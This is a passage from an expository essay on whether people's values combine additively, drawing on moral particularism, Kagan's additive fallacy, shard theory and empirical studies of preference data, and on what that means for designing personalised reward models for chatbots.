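Holists have names for the ways context can affect a reason. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, illustrate them with a funny remark. Its humour is a reason to make it only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an *enabler*. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a *defeater*, which means the humour is no longer a reason to make it at all. An unduly sombre mood is an *intensifier*, which strengthens the reason because humour is more welcome, while an *attenuator* weakens the reason.

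Intensifiers and attenuators change a weight, and defeaters and missing enablers set it to zero, so all four fit the view that context can change a weight but not reverse its direction. Some of the best-known examples fit this view too. If a promise made under duress gives a person no reason to keep it, its weight is zero. In Dancy's example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that does not count in favour of doing it, so its weight is also zero. Only cases like the drug and the protest require a reversal.

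*Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2018) discusses a middle position, weak particularism, on which some considerations change direction with context and others never do. Anyone who holds this view cannot assume that all reasons vary, so they have to show case by case which ones do. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) gives a possible example of a constant reason. The fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against the action.

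### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) retells an argument of this kind that James Rachels made in 1975. One man sets out to drown his cousin and does so. Another intends the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. Neither seems morally worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter here, and therefore does not matter in euthanasia either.

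Rachels's last step relies on the unstated premise that a factor makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. Kagan (1988) named this mistake in *The additive fallacy*. If a factor's contribution depends on the other factors present, the difference between killing and letting die could be irrelevant when comparing two murderous cousins but matter a great deal when comparing two doctors.

Brown illustrates such a dependence with a view of Kant's that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, as when someone takes pleasure in cruelty. We couldn't learn how happiness matters for vicious people by comparing a happy virtuous person with an unhappy one. The four combinations of virtue and happiness can have the same pattern as Nora's table, with opposite effects in the two columns.

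The fallacy is just as easy to commit with preference pairs. A researcher might show Nora comments that differ only in bluntness, always on finished drafts with a week to go, and measure a D of 2. Although the pairs are well controlled, the researcher can't use them to predict what she wants in the other three situations. Kagan's objection means that one comparison, however well controlled, cannot establish that weights stay the same across situations, but it leaves open whether they vary.

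Geoff Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* examines what fixed weights can represent. Each factor x is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and a person ought to act if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is high enough. Keeling borrows John Horty's example of a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, though rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose the runner ought to go out if it is both hot and rainy, or neither. This is the same pattern as in Nora's table, so no fixed weights fit it.

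Keeling doesn't think this refutes the additive model, because its defenders can say that heat and rain are not the runner's ultimate reasons. His own objection concerns simpler cases. A gardener might buy a plant only if it both needs little water and flowers in summer, while a shopper might go into a shop if it sells either beans or scarves. With equal weights, a present factor (+1) and an absent one (−1) sum to zero, so no single rule for ties can give "no" to the gardener and "yes" to the shopper. Adding a constant solves this, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only if both factors are present, and x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive if at least one is. Keeling rejects the constant as an account of how reasons work, but a reward model can include one, like the 3 in Ines's formula. Even with a constant, an additive model cannot represent the cases of Nora and the runner.

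### Constant duties and finer descriptions

W. D. Ross, whose theory of duty dates from 1930, is Dancy's main example of a philosopher who thinks a reason always counts in the same direction. Ross lists basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, any of which may be outweighed by another. A follower of Ross can therefore say that a promise made under duress still counts a little in favour of keeping it, but is outweighed by stronger considerations. Similarly, the people in Levine's experiments who endorsed a kind lie may still have counted honesty against it. With real choices, a weight of 0.1 would look the same as a weight of zero, so to tell a weak reason from an absent one we would need a choice that is otherwise evenly balanced, which the promise could tip.

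Ross can also accept that many everyday reasons vary. Dancy gives the example of taking a train to London to see his son Hugh. Hugh's expecting him is a reason to go in some cases but not others, depending on whether Dancy has promised. For Ross, the duty to keep promises is basic, and the reason to take the train derives from it. Crisp objects that all of Dancy's examples involve reasons like this, which are not ultimate.

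A third reply is to rewrite the value so that it needs no exception. If the exception is promises made under duress, then on this view the person's value was always "keep promises freely given", not "keep promises". Let p be 1 if the person promised and q be 1 if there was a threat. If a promise has weight 2 without a threat and 0 with one, it contributes 2p − 2pq, which contains an interaction. But if n is defined as p(1 − q), which is 1 only for a promise freely given, the contribution becomes 2n, which has no interaction.

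Dancy responds that the promise is a reason to act, but the absence of a threat is not. It only allows the promise to count as a reason. Other exceptions, such as a promise to do something immoral, each add a clause to the generalist's description of the reason. Dancy argues that the resulting description is guaranteed to contain a reason somewhere, but does not describe that reason any better.

The philosophical distinction between context changing a person's values and changing only how they apply seems sound, but the person's choices can't show which is happening. Let p be 1 if a promise was made, q be 1 if there was a threat, and n be 1 if a promise was made without a threat, with each 0 otherwise. Then 2p − 2pq and 2n are equal in every case, so they predict the same choices. The distinction could still affect how easily a model learns. A model that stores "threats cancel obligations"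 as a separate rule could apply it to contracts as well as promises, while a model that stores only "promises freely given" would have to learn about contracts separately.

### When a value becomes a list of cases

A description of a value can fit any set of choices if it has enough clauses. One with a clause for every combination of circumstances would fit Nora's choices perfectly, but it would fit random clicks equally well.

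Brown's article shows why redescription always succeeds. For almost any way of valuing whole cases, there is an additive way that gives them the same values, as long as the parts can be as specific as necessary. Nora's four situations can serve as an example. Take four statements, each of which rules out one situation, such as "this is not a finished draft due today". In any situation, the three statements that rule out the others are true. Let the value of each statement be −D for the situation it rules out:

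| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Not a finished draft with a week left | −2 |
| Not a finished draft due today | 2 |
| Not an unfinished draft with a week left | 2 |
| Not an unfinished draft due today | −2 |

For a finished draft with a week left, the last three are true, and 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is Nora's D. The sums for the other three situations are also correct. Her preferences are now perfectly additive, but it took four numbers to describe four situations, and those numbers don't help predict her preference in a fifth. Brown concludes that whether value is additive matters only where the parts could exist on their own.

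Philosophers on both sides of the debate refuse to call such a list a principle. The usual grounds, according to Ridge and McKeever's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that the list is "massively disjunctive", includes irrelevant details, and explains nothing. They also report a worry that if all the circumstances were part of the reason itself, the same reason would seldom occur twice. This is a practical problem for a reward model, because it learns from repetition.

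A useful way to tell a value from a list of cases is to check whether each clause also gets cases right that nobody had in mind when adding it. This is more useful than counting clauses, because no particular number marks the point where a value turns into a list. "Freely given" passes the test because someone might add it with threats in mind and find that it also deals with blackmail. For Nora, a promising description is "comments I can use at this stage", which covers all four of her situations. It also implies that if the funder extends the deadline by a week at four in the afternoon, she should want blunt comments again. If she doesn't, the description only summarised her past choices.

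Existing datasets rarely have enough examples per person for this test. PersonalRewardBench has five to seven situations per person, so each of Nora's four cells would have one or two examples. A description with four clauses would fit them all, leaving almost no examples to check it against.

### Values as dispositions that context activates

Some alignment researchers doubt that people's choices reflect a ranking of values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022 as an account of how people and AI systems come to have values. On this theory, a value is a disposition that past rewards have strengthened, and it becomes active in situations similar to those that led to the rewards. Nora might have learned to seek criticism because early criticism improved her applications, and to seek reassurance because it helped her through bad afternoons. She would then seek criticism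 when she has a finished draft and a week left, and reassurance when a deadline is close. The question of which she values more in general may have no answer.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated people. It treats Schwartz's values as activations that change with context, so that after an exhausting day hedonism may become stronger and suppress self-direction. A separate program, trained on records of real behaviour, then picks the candidate action that best fits the activated values. Adding this program raised the accuracy of predicted review ratings from 43% to 47%. The gain is weak evidence about values themselves, because a program trained on real behaviour might improve predictions whether or not context changes people's values.

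The main objection to shard theory is that it can explain any choice after the fact. If Nora does something unexpected, defenders can say that the situation activated another disposition. The theory can be tested when the history of rewards is known, because a disposition should then appear in situations that resemble the rewarded ones, but nobody has such a history for a chatbot's users. People also make choices for situations they are not in, which a set of local habits does not readily explain. For example, Nora might ask in the morning for gentle comments later that day. Defenders can add a disposition to plan ahead, but if it compares situations and settles conflicts between them, it begins to resemble the general ranking that the theory was meant to replace.

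### Which views predict different choices

| View | What a reward model would store | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values | Each value's importance to the user, and a shared rule for when it is relevant | Give candour more weight under a deadline while another user gives it less |
| Changing weights | A rule that sets each value's weight, never below zero, from the user and the situation | Prefer the less candid of two otherwise equal responses |
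| Holism of reasons | A rule that can also make a weight negative | Nothing |
| Finer descriptions | Fixed weights on more specific values, and a way to recognise when each applies | Nothing, if there is no limit on clauses |
| Activated dispositions | Learned habits, with the situations that trigger each | Nothing, unless the history of rewards is known |

The clearest test compares two versions of a response that differ in one respect. Suppose a user likes a joke in a birthday message but dislikes the same joke in a letter of condolence. The weight of humour has changed from positive to negative, as a holist would expect. Someone who believes that each value always counts in the same direction can answer that the user values kindness, and that the joke is kind in the birthday message and unkind in the letter. The two sides then predict the same choices, and would differ only if they had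 agreed beforehand on a list of considerations and on how to recognise each one.

A reward model's designer has to decide, in some form, whether context changes a user's values or only how they apply. If the model scores features such as humour, bluntness or length, it needs weights that can become negative. If it scores kindness, positive weights may be enough, but part of the model must then distinguish situations where a joke is kind from those where the same joke is unkind. Either way, the model needs information about the situation. This is true even if values are stable, because a list of importance scores does not specify when each value is relevant.

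Reversals do not make a person unpredictable. A review of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as arguing that we can rely on people to act sensibly even if no principles tell us what they will do. His opponents add that the way a reason counts can vary according to a rule. On one reading, for example, Kant counts a person's happiness in favour of an action only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law. A reward model can learn such a rule from enough examples.

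Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to the stronger claim that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. He objects that this makes it unclear what "counting in favour" means. A reward model is a finite formula, so if the particularists were right about some user, no model could match that person in every conceivable situation. But a model would only need to match the person in the situations they actually bring to it.

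## Evidence on how far people's judgements depend on combinations of factors

Matching Nora's preferences is harder the more they vary between the situations she brings to a chatbot. Nora is invented, and Dancy's examples show that a reason can reverse, but not how often people's reasons do. Some researchers have followed the same people through several situations to find out whether their priorities change. Others have varied several factors at once and tested whether the effects add up.

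### General values and particular situations

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re³Culture, a dataset of value judgements on more than 6,000 questions by more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant filled in a 21-item questionnaire on the general importance of Schwartz's ten values. Participants also chose topics, such as family or work, and within each topic a question that they rated at least 4 out of 5 for realism, importance to their culture and distinctiveness. For each question, they picked from a list the values that mattered to their judgement, ranked them, and wrote the answer they would recommend. They did this both from their own point of view and from the one they believed their community expected.

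The researchers tested whether people's questionnaire scores predict their rankings. The labels on the lists were more specific than Schwartz's ten values, so an AI model, GPT-5.4, assigned each label to one of the ten. A participant's first-ranked value counted as 2 and their other chosen values as 1. For example, the questionnaire order is wrong for a participant who scores self-direction above security but ranks security first and self-direction second on whether an adult son should take a job abroad. Across all pairs with unequal ranks, the questionnaire order was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from participants with more dissimilar values predicted the rankings less well. This suggests the scores carry some information about the person, but very little about which value will come first in a given case.

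This result is harder for Schwartz's account to explain than the surveys in which people rated a value's importance in a particular dispute. Participants had picked both values in every pair, so both were relevant, and on his account the more important one should usually have taken priority. A defender can still reply that relevance comes in degrees, and that security was more relevant to the question about the job.

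The test was also demanding. The comparison included only values that a participant picked, so it left out correct predictions from the questionnaire about what people would not pick, such as that someone who cares little for power will seldom pick it. Yao and colleagues had also kept only questions where a change of priorities could plausibly change the answer. General values might do better on questions that are not such close calls.

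Errors of measurement push the figure towards 50% too. The questionnaire has only about two items per value. GPT-5.4 saw each label without the participant's answer, and had to choose a single value even for a label such as "respect for parents", which could belong under tradition, conformity or benevolence. Suppose such errors make a share s of the comparisons random. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

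0.5 + (1 − s)(a − 0.5).

If half the comparisons were random, a measured accuracy of 53% would mean a true accuracy of 56%. A true accuracy of 80% would require 90% of the comparisons to be random. Poor measurement could therefore hide a modest relationship between general values and particular priorities, but probably not a strong one.

The participants' own rankings may also be imprecise. Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each written answer fitted the accompanying ranking. About 95% of answers were consistent with the chosen values, but only 35% clearly reflected their order. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 85% and 13%. So the order matters somewhat, but most answers would have read much the same with another order.

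Yao and colleagues also report that the relative weight of values differs between topics. In questions about personal life choices, self-direction received 36% of the total weight and conformity 12%. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20% and self-direction 15%. These are averages over many people, so they are evidence of a shared effect of context, the term b(c) in the earlier decomposition.

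The averages don't even show that any individual's priorities changed, because participants chose their own topics. If people who favour conformity tended to choose questions about law, and those who favour self-direction to choose questions about their own lives, the average ranking would reverse between topics even if every individual's ranking stayed the same. To find an interaction between person and context, researchers need to compare the same people across the same topics and see whether some shift more than others or in the opposite direction.

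### Values shown in different relationships

A smaller study has more observations of each person in each setting. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people, each log covering one relationship or group. They split the logs into conversations wherever two hours passed without a message. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's values in each conversation, or recorded that there was no evidence. They took a weighted average of these ratings to get one profile per relationship.

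To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers built them from 70% of the conversations and matched each remaining conversation to the nearest profile. The matches identified the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and were better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants. Random errors in the ratings could not produce this result, because an error in one conversation would not recur in another. The differences between relationships are therefore real, although most conversations were matched to the wrong relationship.

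Participants also recognised the differences. Before they saw any results, they said whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2% of their answers matched the direction the system had inferred. Koo and colleagues asked each person only about their ten largest statistically significant differences, so agreement on smaller differences may well be lower.

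The effect of the relationship itself is less clear, because each relationship comes with its own topics, roles and platform. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible, but anyone would talk about achievement there. Another showed more power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, and he attributed this to what each role required. Perhaps most people would shift in the same way on becoming a leader. Each participant had a different set of relationships, so the study cannot separate responses to a role that people share from those particular to one person.

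People also do not express everything they care about. Koo and colleagues say that their profiles are not estimates of a person's underlying values, and one participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Outside readers did not check the ratings, because that would have exposed private conversations. One participant rejected a low score for universalism in his chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally.

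One interview raises a problem for any value profile. A participant compared her security scores for two work relationships and found that they referred to different things. One score came from her cautious wording when she asked for permission to run a study, and the other from her worries about data privacy. A reward model that received "security: high" for both could not predict that she might want careful phrasing in the first case and a list of risks in the second.

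### Traits as distributions of states

Personality psychologists have studied variation within people for much longer. As Harry and Feng recount, William Fleeson and others found that most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within people, from one moment to the next. Whole Trait Theory, which grew out of this work, describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. An extravert is sometimes quiet and an introvert is sometimes loud, but their average behaviour differs.

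People's averages can be very stable even when a large share of the variance is within people. Suppose the variance within people is three times the variance between them. On a single occasion, stable differences between people then account for 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, of the variance. If we average 30 independent occasions for each person, the variance within people shrinks to 3/30 of the variance between them, and stable differences account for 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. A persona can therefore summarise someone's average accurately and still poorly predict what that person will want on a particular occasion.

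Some of the variation in how a person behaves is shared with other people. For example, nearly everyone is quieter at a funeral. Fleeson's work is also about how people behave, whereas a reward model has to predict which response they prefer. Someone who is anxious today, for instance, may or may not want a different kind of answer.

### When noise looks like change within a person

The Chameleon dataset, which supplied the Reddit posts that Harry and Feng analysed, illustrates how easily noise can be mistaken for variation within people. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored three posts from each of 1,667 users on 26 dimensions, including personality traits, Schwartz's values and attitudes to risk. They used two methods. One counted words from existing dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other used a language model to find psychological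 patterns in the text. In both, GPT-4o then filled in personality and value questionnaires as if it had written the post.

Harry and colleagues report that 72% to 74% of the variance was within people, and conclude that context matters two to three times as much as stable differences between people. But their calculation does not separate context from error. They also acknowledge that sampling error inflates the share they attribute to differences between people, because they have only three posts per user.

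The size of that inflation matters. Suppose every score were pure noise with a variance of 1. Users' averages over three posts would still differ by chance, with a variance of 1/3. An analyst who took this for real differences between users would put their share at

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%,

and assign the other 75% to variation within people. Scores that contained no information about anyone would thus give almost the published result. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would make the shares vary more across the 26 dimensions, but with 1,667 users, pure noise would give a figure close to 25% nearly every time.

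When Harry and Feng corrected for this on the five personality traits, the share between people fell to about 1%. This drop is not good evidence that context matters more, because a personality measure that finds almost no stable differences between 1,667 people is probably not measuring personality well, and pure noise would give a corrected share of zero.

The two scoring methods provide a check on this, because their scores should correlate across posts if both measure the author's state of mind. The average correlation between their scores for the same dimension was only 0.06. If the methods measured the same thing with independent errors of equal size, that correlation would mean that 94% of the variance in each method's scores was error. Harry and colleagues attribute the low figure to differences in calibration, but a correlation does not fall merely because one method gives higher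 or more widely spread scores.

They place more weight on another comparison, in which the two methods' scores across the 26 dimensions of a single post had an average correlation of 0.71. A correlation this high can arise even if the scores contain no information about the author. If nearly every post scores higher on benevolence than on power, the two sets of scores will share that pattern on every post, including posts that both methods scored wrongly.

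The researchers also sorted the posts into six psychological types, and found that 94.7% of users had posts of at least two types and 50.7% had posts of three. This is weak evidence that people change with context, because chance alone would produce similar figures. If posts were assigned at random to six equally common types, 97.2% of users would have at least two types and 55.6% would have three. If some types were more common than others, both figures would fall towards the observed ones.

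Better evidence comes from particular forums. Harry and colleagues made five predictions, including that posts in a personal-finance forum would express more concern with security and achievement, and that posts in forums on depression and suicide would score higher on neuroticism. All five held under both scoring methods, after allowing for stable differences between users. So forums do affect what people express, but these are average effects on everyone who posts there and don't show that individuals respond differently from one another.

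### Why weighted sums predict so well

Research on whether factors combine additively has mostly used a different kind of task, in which people judge cases from a list of features. This research provides strong evidence that interactions matter little. In the decades after the Second World War, psychologists fitted weighted sums of test scores and symptoms to clinicians' diagnoses, and adding interactions usually improved the fit only a little. Robyn Dawes argued in a well-known 1979 article that even sums with equal weights often do nearly as well as sums with carefully fitted weights, provided that each factor counts in the right direction. Dawes was largely concerned with predicting outcomes, such as how well students would do, so his result is partly about the world and not only about how people judge it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making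 Models to Improve AI Alignment*, cite Dawes among several studies in which simple models predicted people's responses well.

This success is real, but a weighted sum can predict well even when factors interact. Consider another colleague of Nora's, Omar, whose preference for blunt comments over gentle ones is:

| Omar | Draft finished | Draft unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| A week left | 3 | 1 |
| Due today | 2 | −2 |

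The deadline lowers his preference by 1 when the draft is finished and by 3 when it is unfinished. The best weighted sum gives 3.5 and 0.5 in the top row and 1.5 and −1.5 in the bottom row. It still gets the direction right in all four situations and accounts for 93% of the variance, leaving 7% for the interaction. For Nora, whose deadline effect changes direction, the best weighted sum accounts for none of the variance.

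The success of weighted sums is therefore good evidence that reversals like Nora's are rare in the tasks that psychologists studied, but weak evidence that the weights stay the same. Wagenmakers and colleagues' count also suggests that reversals are rare, since only four of 66 interactions clearly crossed over.

It is less clear whether this carries over to chatbots. In a diagnosis, people agree which way most factors count, since a worsening symptom is seldom a sign of health. There is no such agreement about bluntness, length or humour, and it is not unusual for the same person to want a long answer to one question and a short one to the next.

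### Interactions in the Moral Machine

The largest test of additivity uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. The data include about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed about 15 million of these decisions, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups crossing the road.

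The researchers started with an additive model. Each character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, has a weight, and the value of saving a group is the sum of its members' weights. The model subtracts a fixed penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. It then applies the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model to the difference between the two groups' values. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network that could learn any combination of the same inputs. They looked for a missing factor where the two models disagreed most, and added it to the additive model.

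| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters, swerving and illegal crossing (additive) | 75.6% |
| With rules for contrasts, such as people against animals | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two and three factors as well | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows roughly the best any model could do without information about the individual. It slightly overstates this limit because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same data they scored it on. Together, all the extra rules and combinations improved on the additive model by only 1.2 percentage points.

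However, the additive model was badly wrong in some dilemmas. Its worst errors came when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. Saving the person incurred both penalties, which together exceeded the difference between the weights of a person and an animal. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 64% of participants would let the car kill the person, but only about 20% of the 2,561 who faced it did.

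Agrawal and colleagues corrected this with a rule that favours people whenever the choice is between people and animals. Giving each person a larger weight instead would also have changed the choices between larger and smaller groups of people.

Large errors like these barely affect average accuracy if the dilemmas are uncommon. When 80% of people choose one option, a model that predicts the other is right for only 20% of them, 60 points below a model that predicts the majority choice. If such dilemmas made up 2% of the data, average accuracy would fall by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points, which is the whole gap in the table. Tiny errors on every dilemma could produce the same gap, so distinguishing the two cases requires results for individual dilemmas. With the same average accuracy, a chatbot that is wrong every time a user is in distress does harm, while one that is slightly worse at everything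 is only a small nuisance.

The researchers then confirmed some of the interactions in new experiments, with predictions registered in advance. In the clearest case, some participants chose between a child and an old person, and others chose between the same two with an adult added to each side. An additive model predicts the same choice in both versions, because the two added adults cancel. The choice did stay the same in seven of the eight comparisons where the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child's side was crossing illegally, the added adult changed people's choices in three of four comparisons, all of which the researchers had predicted. People seem to excuse a child for crossing illegally but not an adult. An additive model might account for this by including a penalty for each adult who crosses illegally, but that factor would be more specific, as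 in the philosophers' finer descriptions.

Another experiment is less conclusive. Participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. An additive model could explain this difference by itself, by giving criminals a low weight. Agrawal and colleagues infer an interaction because their model already had a weight for criminals and still made errors until they exempted criminals from the rule favouring people over animals.

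The models had no information about who was choosing, so these interactions describe how the average participant combines factors. Pooling participants' choices can also hide interactions, because opposite ones cancel out, as Nora's and Tom's preferences did in a shared reward model.

The amount of data also matters. With small samples, the additive models predicted much better than the neural network, which overtook them only as the dataset grew. There are more than 11,000 possible combinations of three factors for an analyst to consider. Even if people's preferences contain interactions, a model that ignores them may predict better until there are enough choices to learn them from, and the median Chatbot Arena user in PersonalRewardBench supplies seven choices.

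### Rules for allocating a kidney

Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each person's decisions. Their participants compare two patients, described by features such as the number of dependants, and choose which should receive a kidney. The models are based on what people say about such choices. In an earlier qualitative study by Keswani and colleagues, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants described several simplifying rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. Others chose the patient favoured by more features, a rule called tallying. Some used one feature differently depending on another.

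Only the last kind of rule involves an interaction between features. Treating dependants as present or absent changes how that feature is measured, but its effect is still the same whatever the other features are. Tallying is a weighted sum with equal weights. Even a rule that goes through the features in order of importance, and moves on only when the patients are tied, needs no interaction if every feature is yes-or-no. With three features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same choices, because the second and third together can never outweigh the first. People can therefore describe their reasoning as a series of conditions and still make the choices that a weighted sum would give.

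Tallying does cause a different problem for reward models. Take three patients:

| Patient | Years waiting | Dependants | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Suppose option A beats B on waiting time and dependants, B beats C on waiting time and years gained, and C beats A on dependants and years gained. A person who picks whichever option is better on more features would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No model that gives each option a single score can reproduce this cycle, even though the features do not interact.

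Cousins and colleagues state a condition for the absence of interactions that researchers could test with choices alone. Suppose an option can be changed in two ways, each affecting a different feature. If the features do not interact, a person's preference between the original and the version with both changes follows from their preferences about the single changes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the differences in score add. If someone prefers the original to each singly changed version 73% of the time, each difference is 1, so the total is 2 and they should prefer the original to the doubly changed version 88% of the time. A clear departure from 88% would suggest an interaction, at least on the model's score scale. Cousins and colleagues also define a weaker condition, which allows a chosen set of features to alter how the others count. A person who considers dependants only when the patient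 is young would violate the first condition but could satisfy the second.

They report that their models predict choices as well as other approaches or better, while using rules that a reader can inspect. This does not establish that the participants follow those rules, since models with quite different rules can predict the same choices about equally well. The direct evidence for conditional rules is therefore what people said about their own reasoning. The weak correlations in PRISM suggest that such accounts need to be checked against people's choices.

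The kidney task is also simpler than judging a chatbot's responses, because the researchers gave participants a short list of features and varied them deliberately, so they could look for a rule linking one feature to another. Two chatbot responses differ in dozens of ways that nobody has listed, and a rule such as "count dependants only for young patients" is much harder to find when the data has no separate entries for dependants or age.

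## What a person's choices reveal about implicit values

Nora may value candour, though she has never said so. This would be an *implicit value*, which a model would have to infer from her votes. That is difficult because a dataset records her votes but not her reasons, a problem Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution.

### One choice, many explanations

Suppose Nora has a week left and picks a 40-word blunt comment over a 120-word gentle one. At least five explanations fit her choice, and a different later comparison would test each one.

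| Possible reason | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| She likes blunt wording | Two comments of equal length that make the same criticism, one of them bluntly |
| She likes short comments | Two equally blunt comments, one of them shorter |
| The comment caught a real error | Two blunt comments, only one of which mentions the error |
| She values candour | A gently worded comment that names the main problem, against a blunt one that avoids it |
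| She has a week left | The same two comments on the day of the deadline |

Combinations of these reasons also fit, so a single vote has 31 possible explanations. More votes help only if the features don't always occur together. If she always has a week left and the blunt comment is always the shorter and more accurate one, all 31 explanations will still fit after a hundred votes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. A reward model has to predict what a person would choose if one feature of a response changed and the rest stayed the same, but it learns from responses whose features tend to occur together. They tested the effect of this using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness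 a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on the texts and choices alone. As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on test pairs similar to the training data fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. On test pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Testing only on similar pairs would hardly have revealed the problem. Such correlation is realistic, as the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback as a whole.

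*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already reported a similar failure on three benchmark tasks. Rewards learned from large amounts of preference data scored well on test pairs but still led to poor behaviour when an agent optimised them.

People also choose their own questions, so a dataset contains each person's preferences only in the situations they ask about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with two groups of labellers, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group saw only prompts that suited its own aim, three reward models each predicted a group's choices on the other group's prompts with just under 55% accuracy. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts. Changes to the network's design also helped, but could not make up for a complete lack of mixed examples. If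 Nora only asks about finished drafts, her votes can't show what she wants for an outline, and a model can only infer it from what other people want.

### The reasons people give

Some datasets do record people's reasons for their choices. PRISM's participants could write open feedback about each conversation, and Yao and colleagues used this feedback to check whether a preference between two responses can stand in for agreement with the participant's values. They selected 200 users who had at least three conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most. GPT-5.4 then labelled the reasons given in each person's feedback, and could assign more than one label.

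| Reason stated | Share of 775 conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Presenting several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

The reasons people mentioned may not be why they voted as they did. Someone who agrees with an answer may just call it helpful, so 11.4% could be too low. Still, it would be hard to defend treating every vote in these conversations as a vote about values.

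Yao and colleagues also asked whether values come up more often when the two responses differ more in the values they endorse. They divided the response pairs into four groups by that difference. From the most similar group to the most different, the share of conversations citing values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. If the groups were equal in size, those shares represent about 11, 30, 27 and 20 conversations. The jump from 11 to 30 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the drop from 30 to 20 is not. The figures therefore rule out a steady rise but don't establish a decline.

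The method may also have distorted the last group. If one response endorsed some value and the other endorsed none, Yao and colleagues scored the pair as maximally different in values. A pair in which one response declined to take a position could get this score, even though a user might reject that response just for being unhelpful.

Even a plain statement of what someone wants may not reveal the value behind it. Yao and colleagues describe two people in Singapore who considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said no, in nearly the same words. One gave priority to educating people with facts and using resources responsibly, the other to people's freedom to choose how they live. A model that learned only from their answers would have no basis for distinguishing them, even though they might well disagree about a compulsory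 lesson on saving energy.

### Circumstances missing from the data

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for any information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who is choosing, what day it is, which instructions the labeller had, and a passing mood. Training on these choices produces the averaging described earlier when there are two responses, and can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority of the votes when there are three or more.

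Say Nora can get a full critique, a list of quick fixes or general encouragement. She has a week left for 60% of her requests, and the application is due today for the other 40%. The numbers are how much each response is worth to her:

| | Full critique | Quick fixes | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week left (60%) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Due today (40%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 2 |

She compares every pair equally often and always picks the option worth more to her at the time, but nobody records the deadline. The critique wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. Quick fixes win 40% against the critique and 100% against encouragement, an average of 70%. Encouragement averages 20%.

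Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by this average, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. Quick fixes therefore come first, although Nora picks the critique over them 60% of the time and gets twice as much from it on average. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for quick fixes, 1.24 for the critique and 0 for encouragement, so the model predicts that she will pick quick fixes over the critique 58% of the time.

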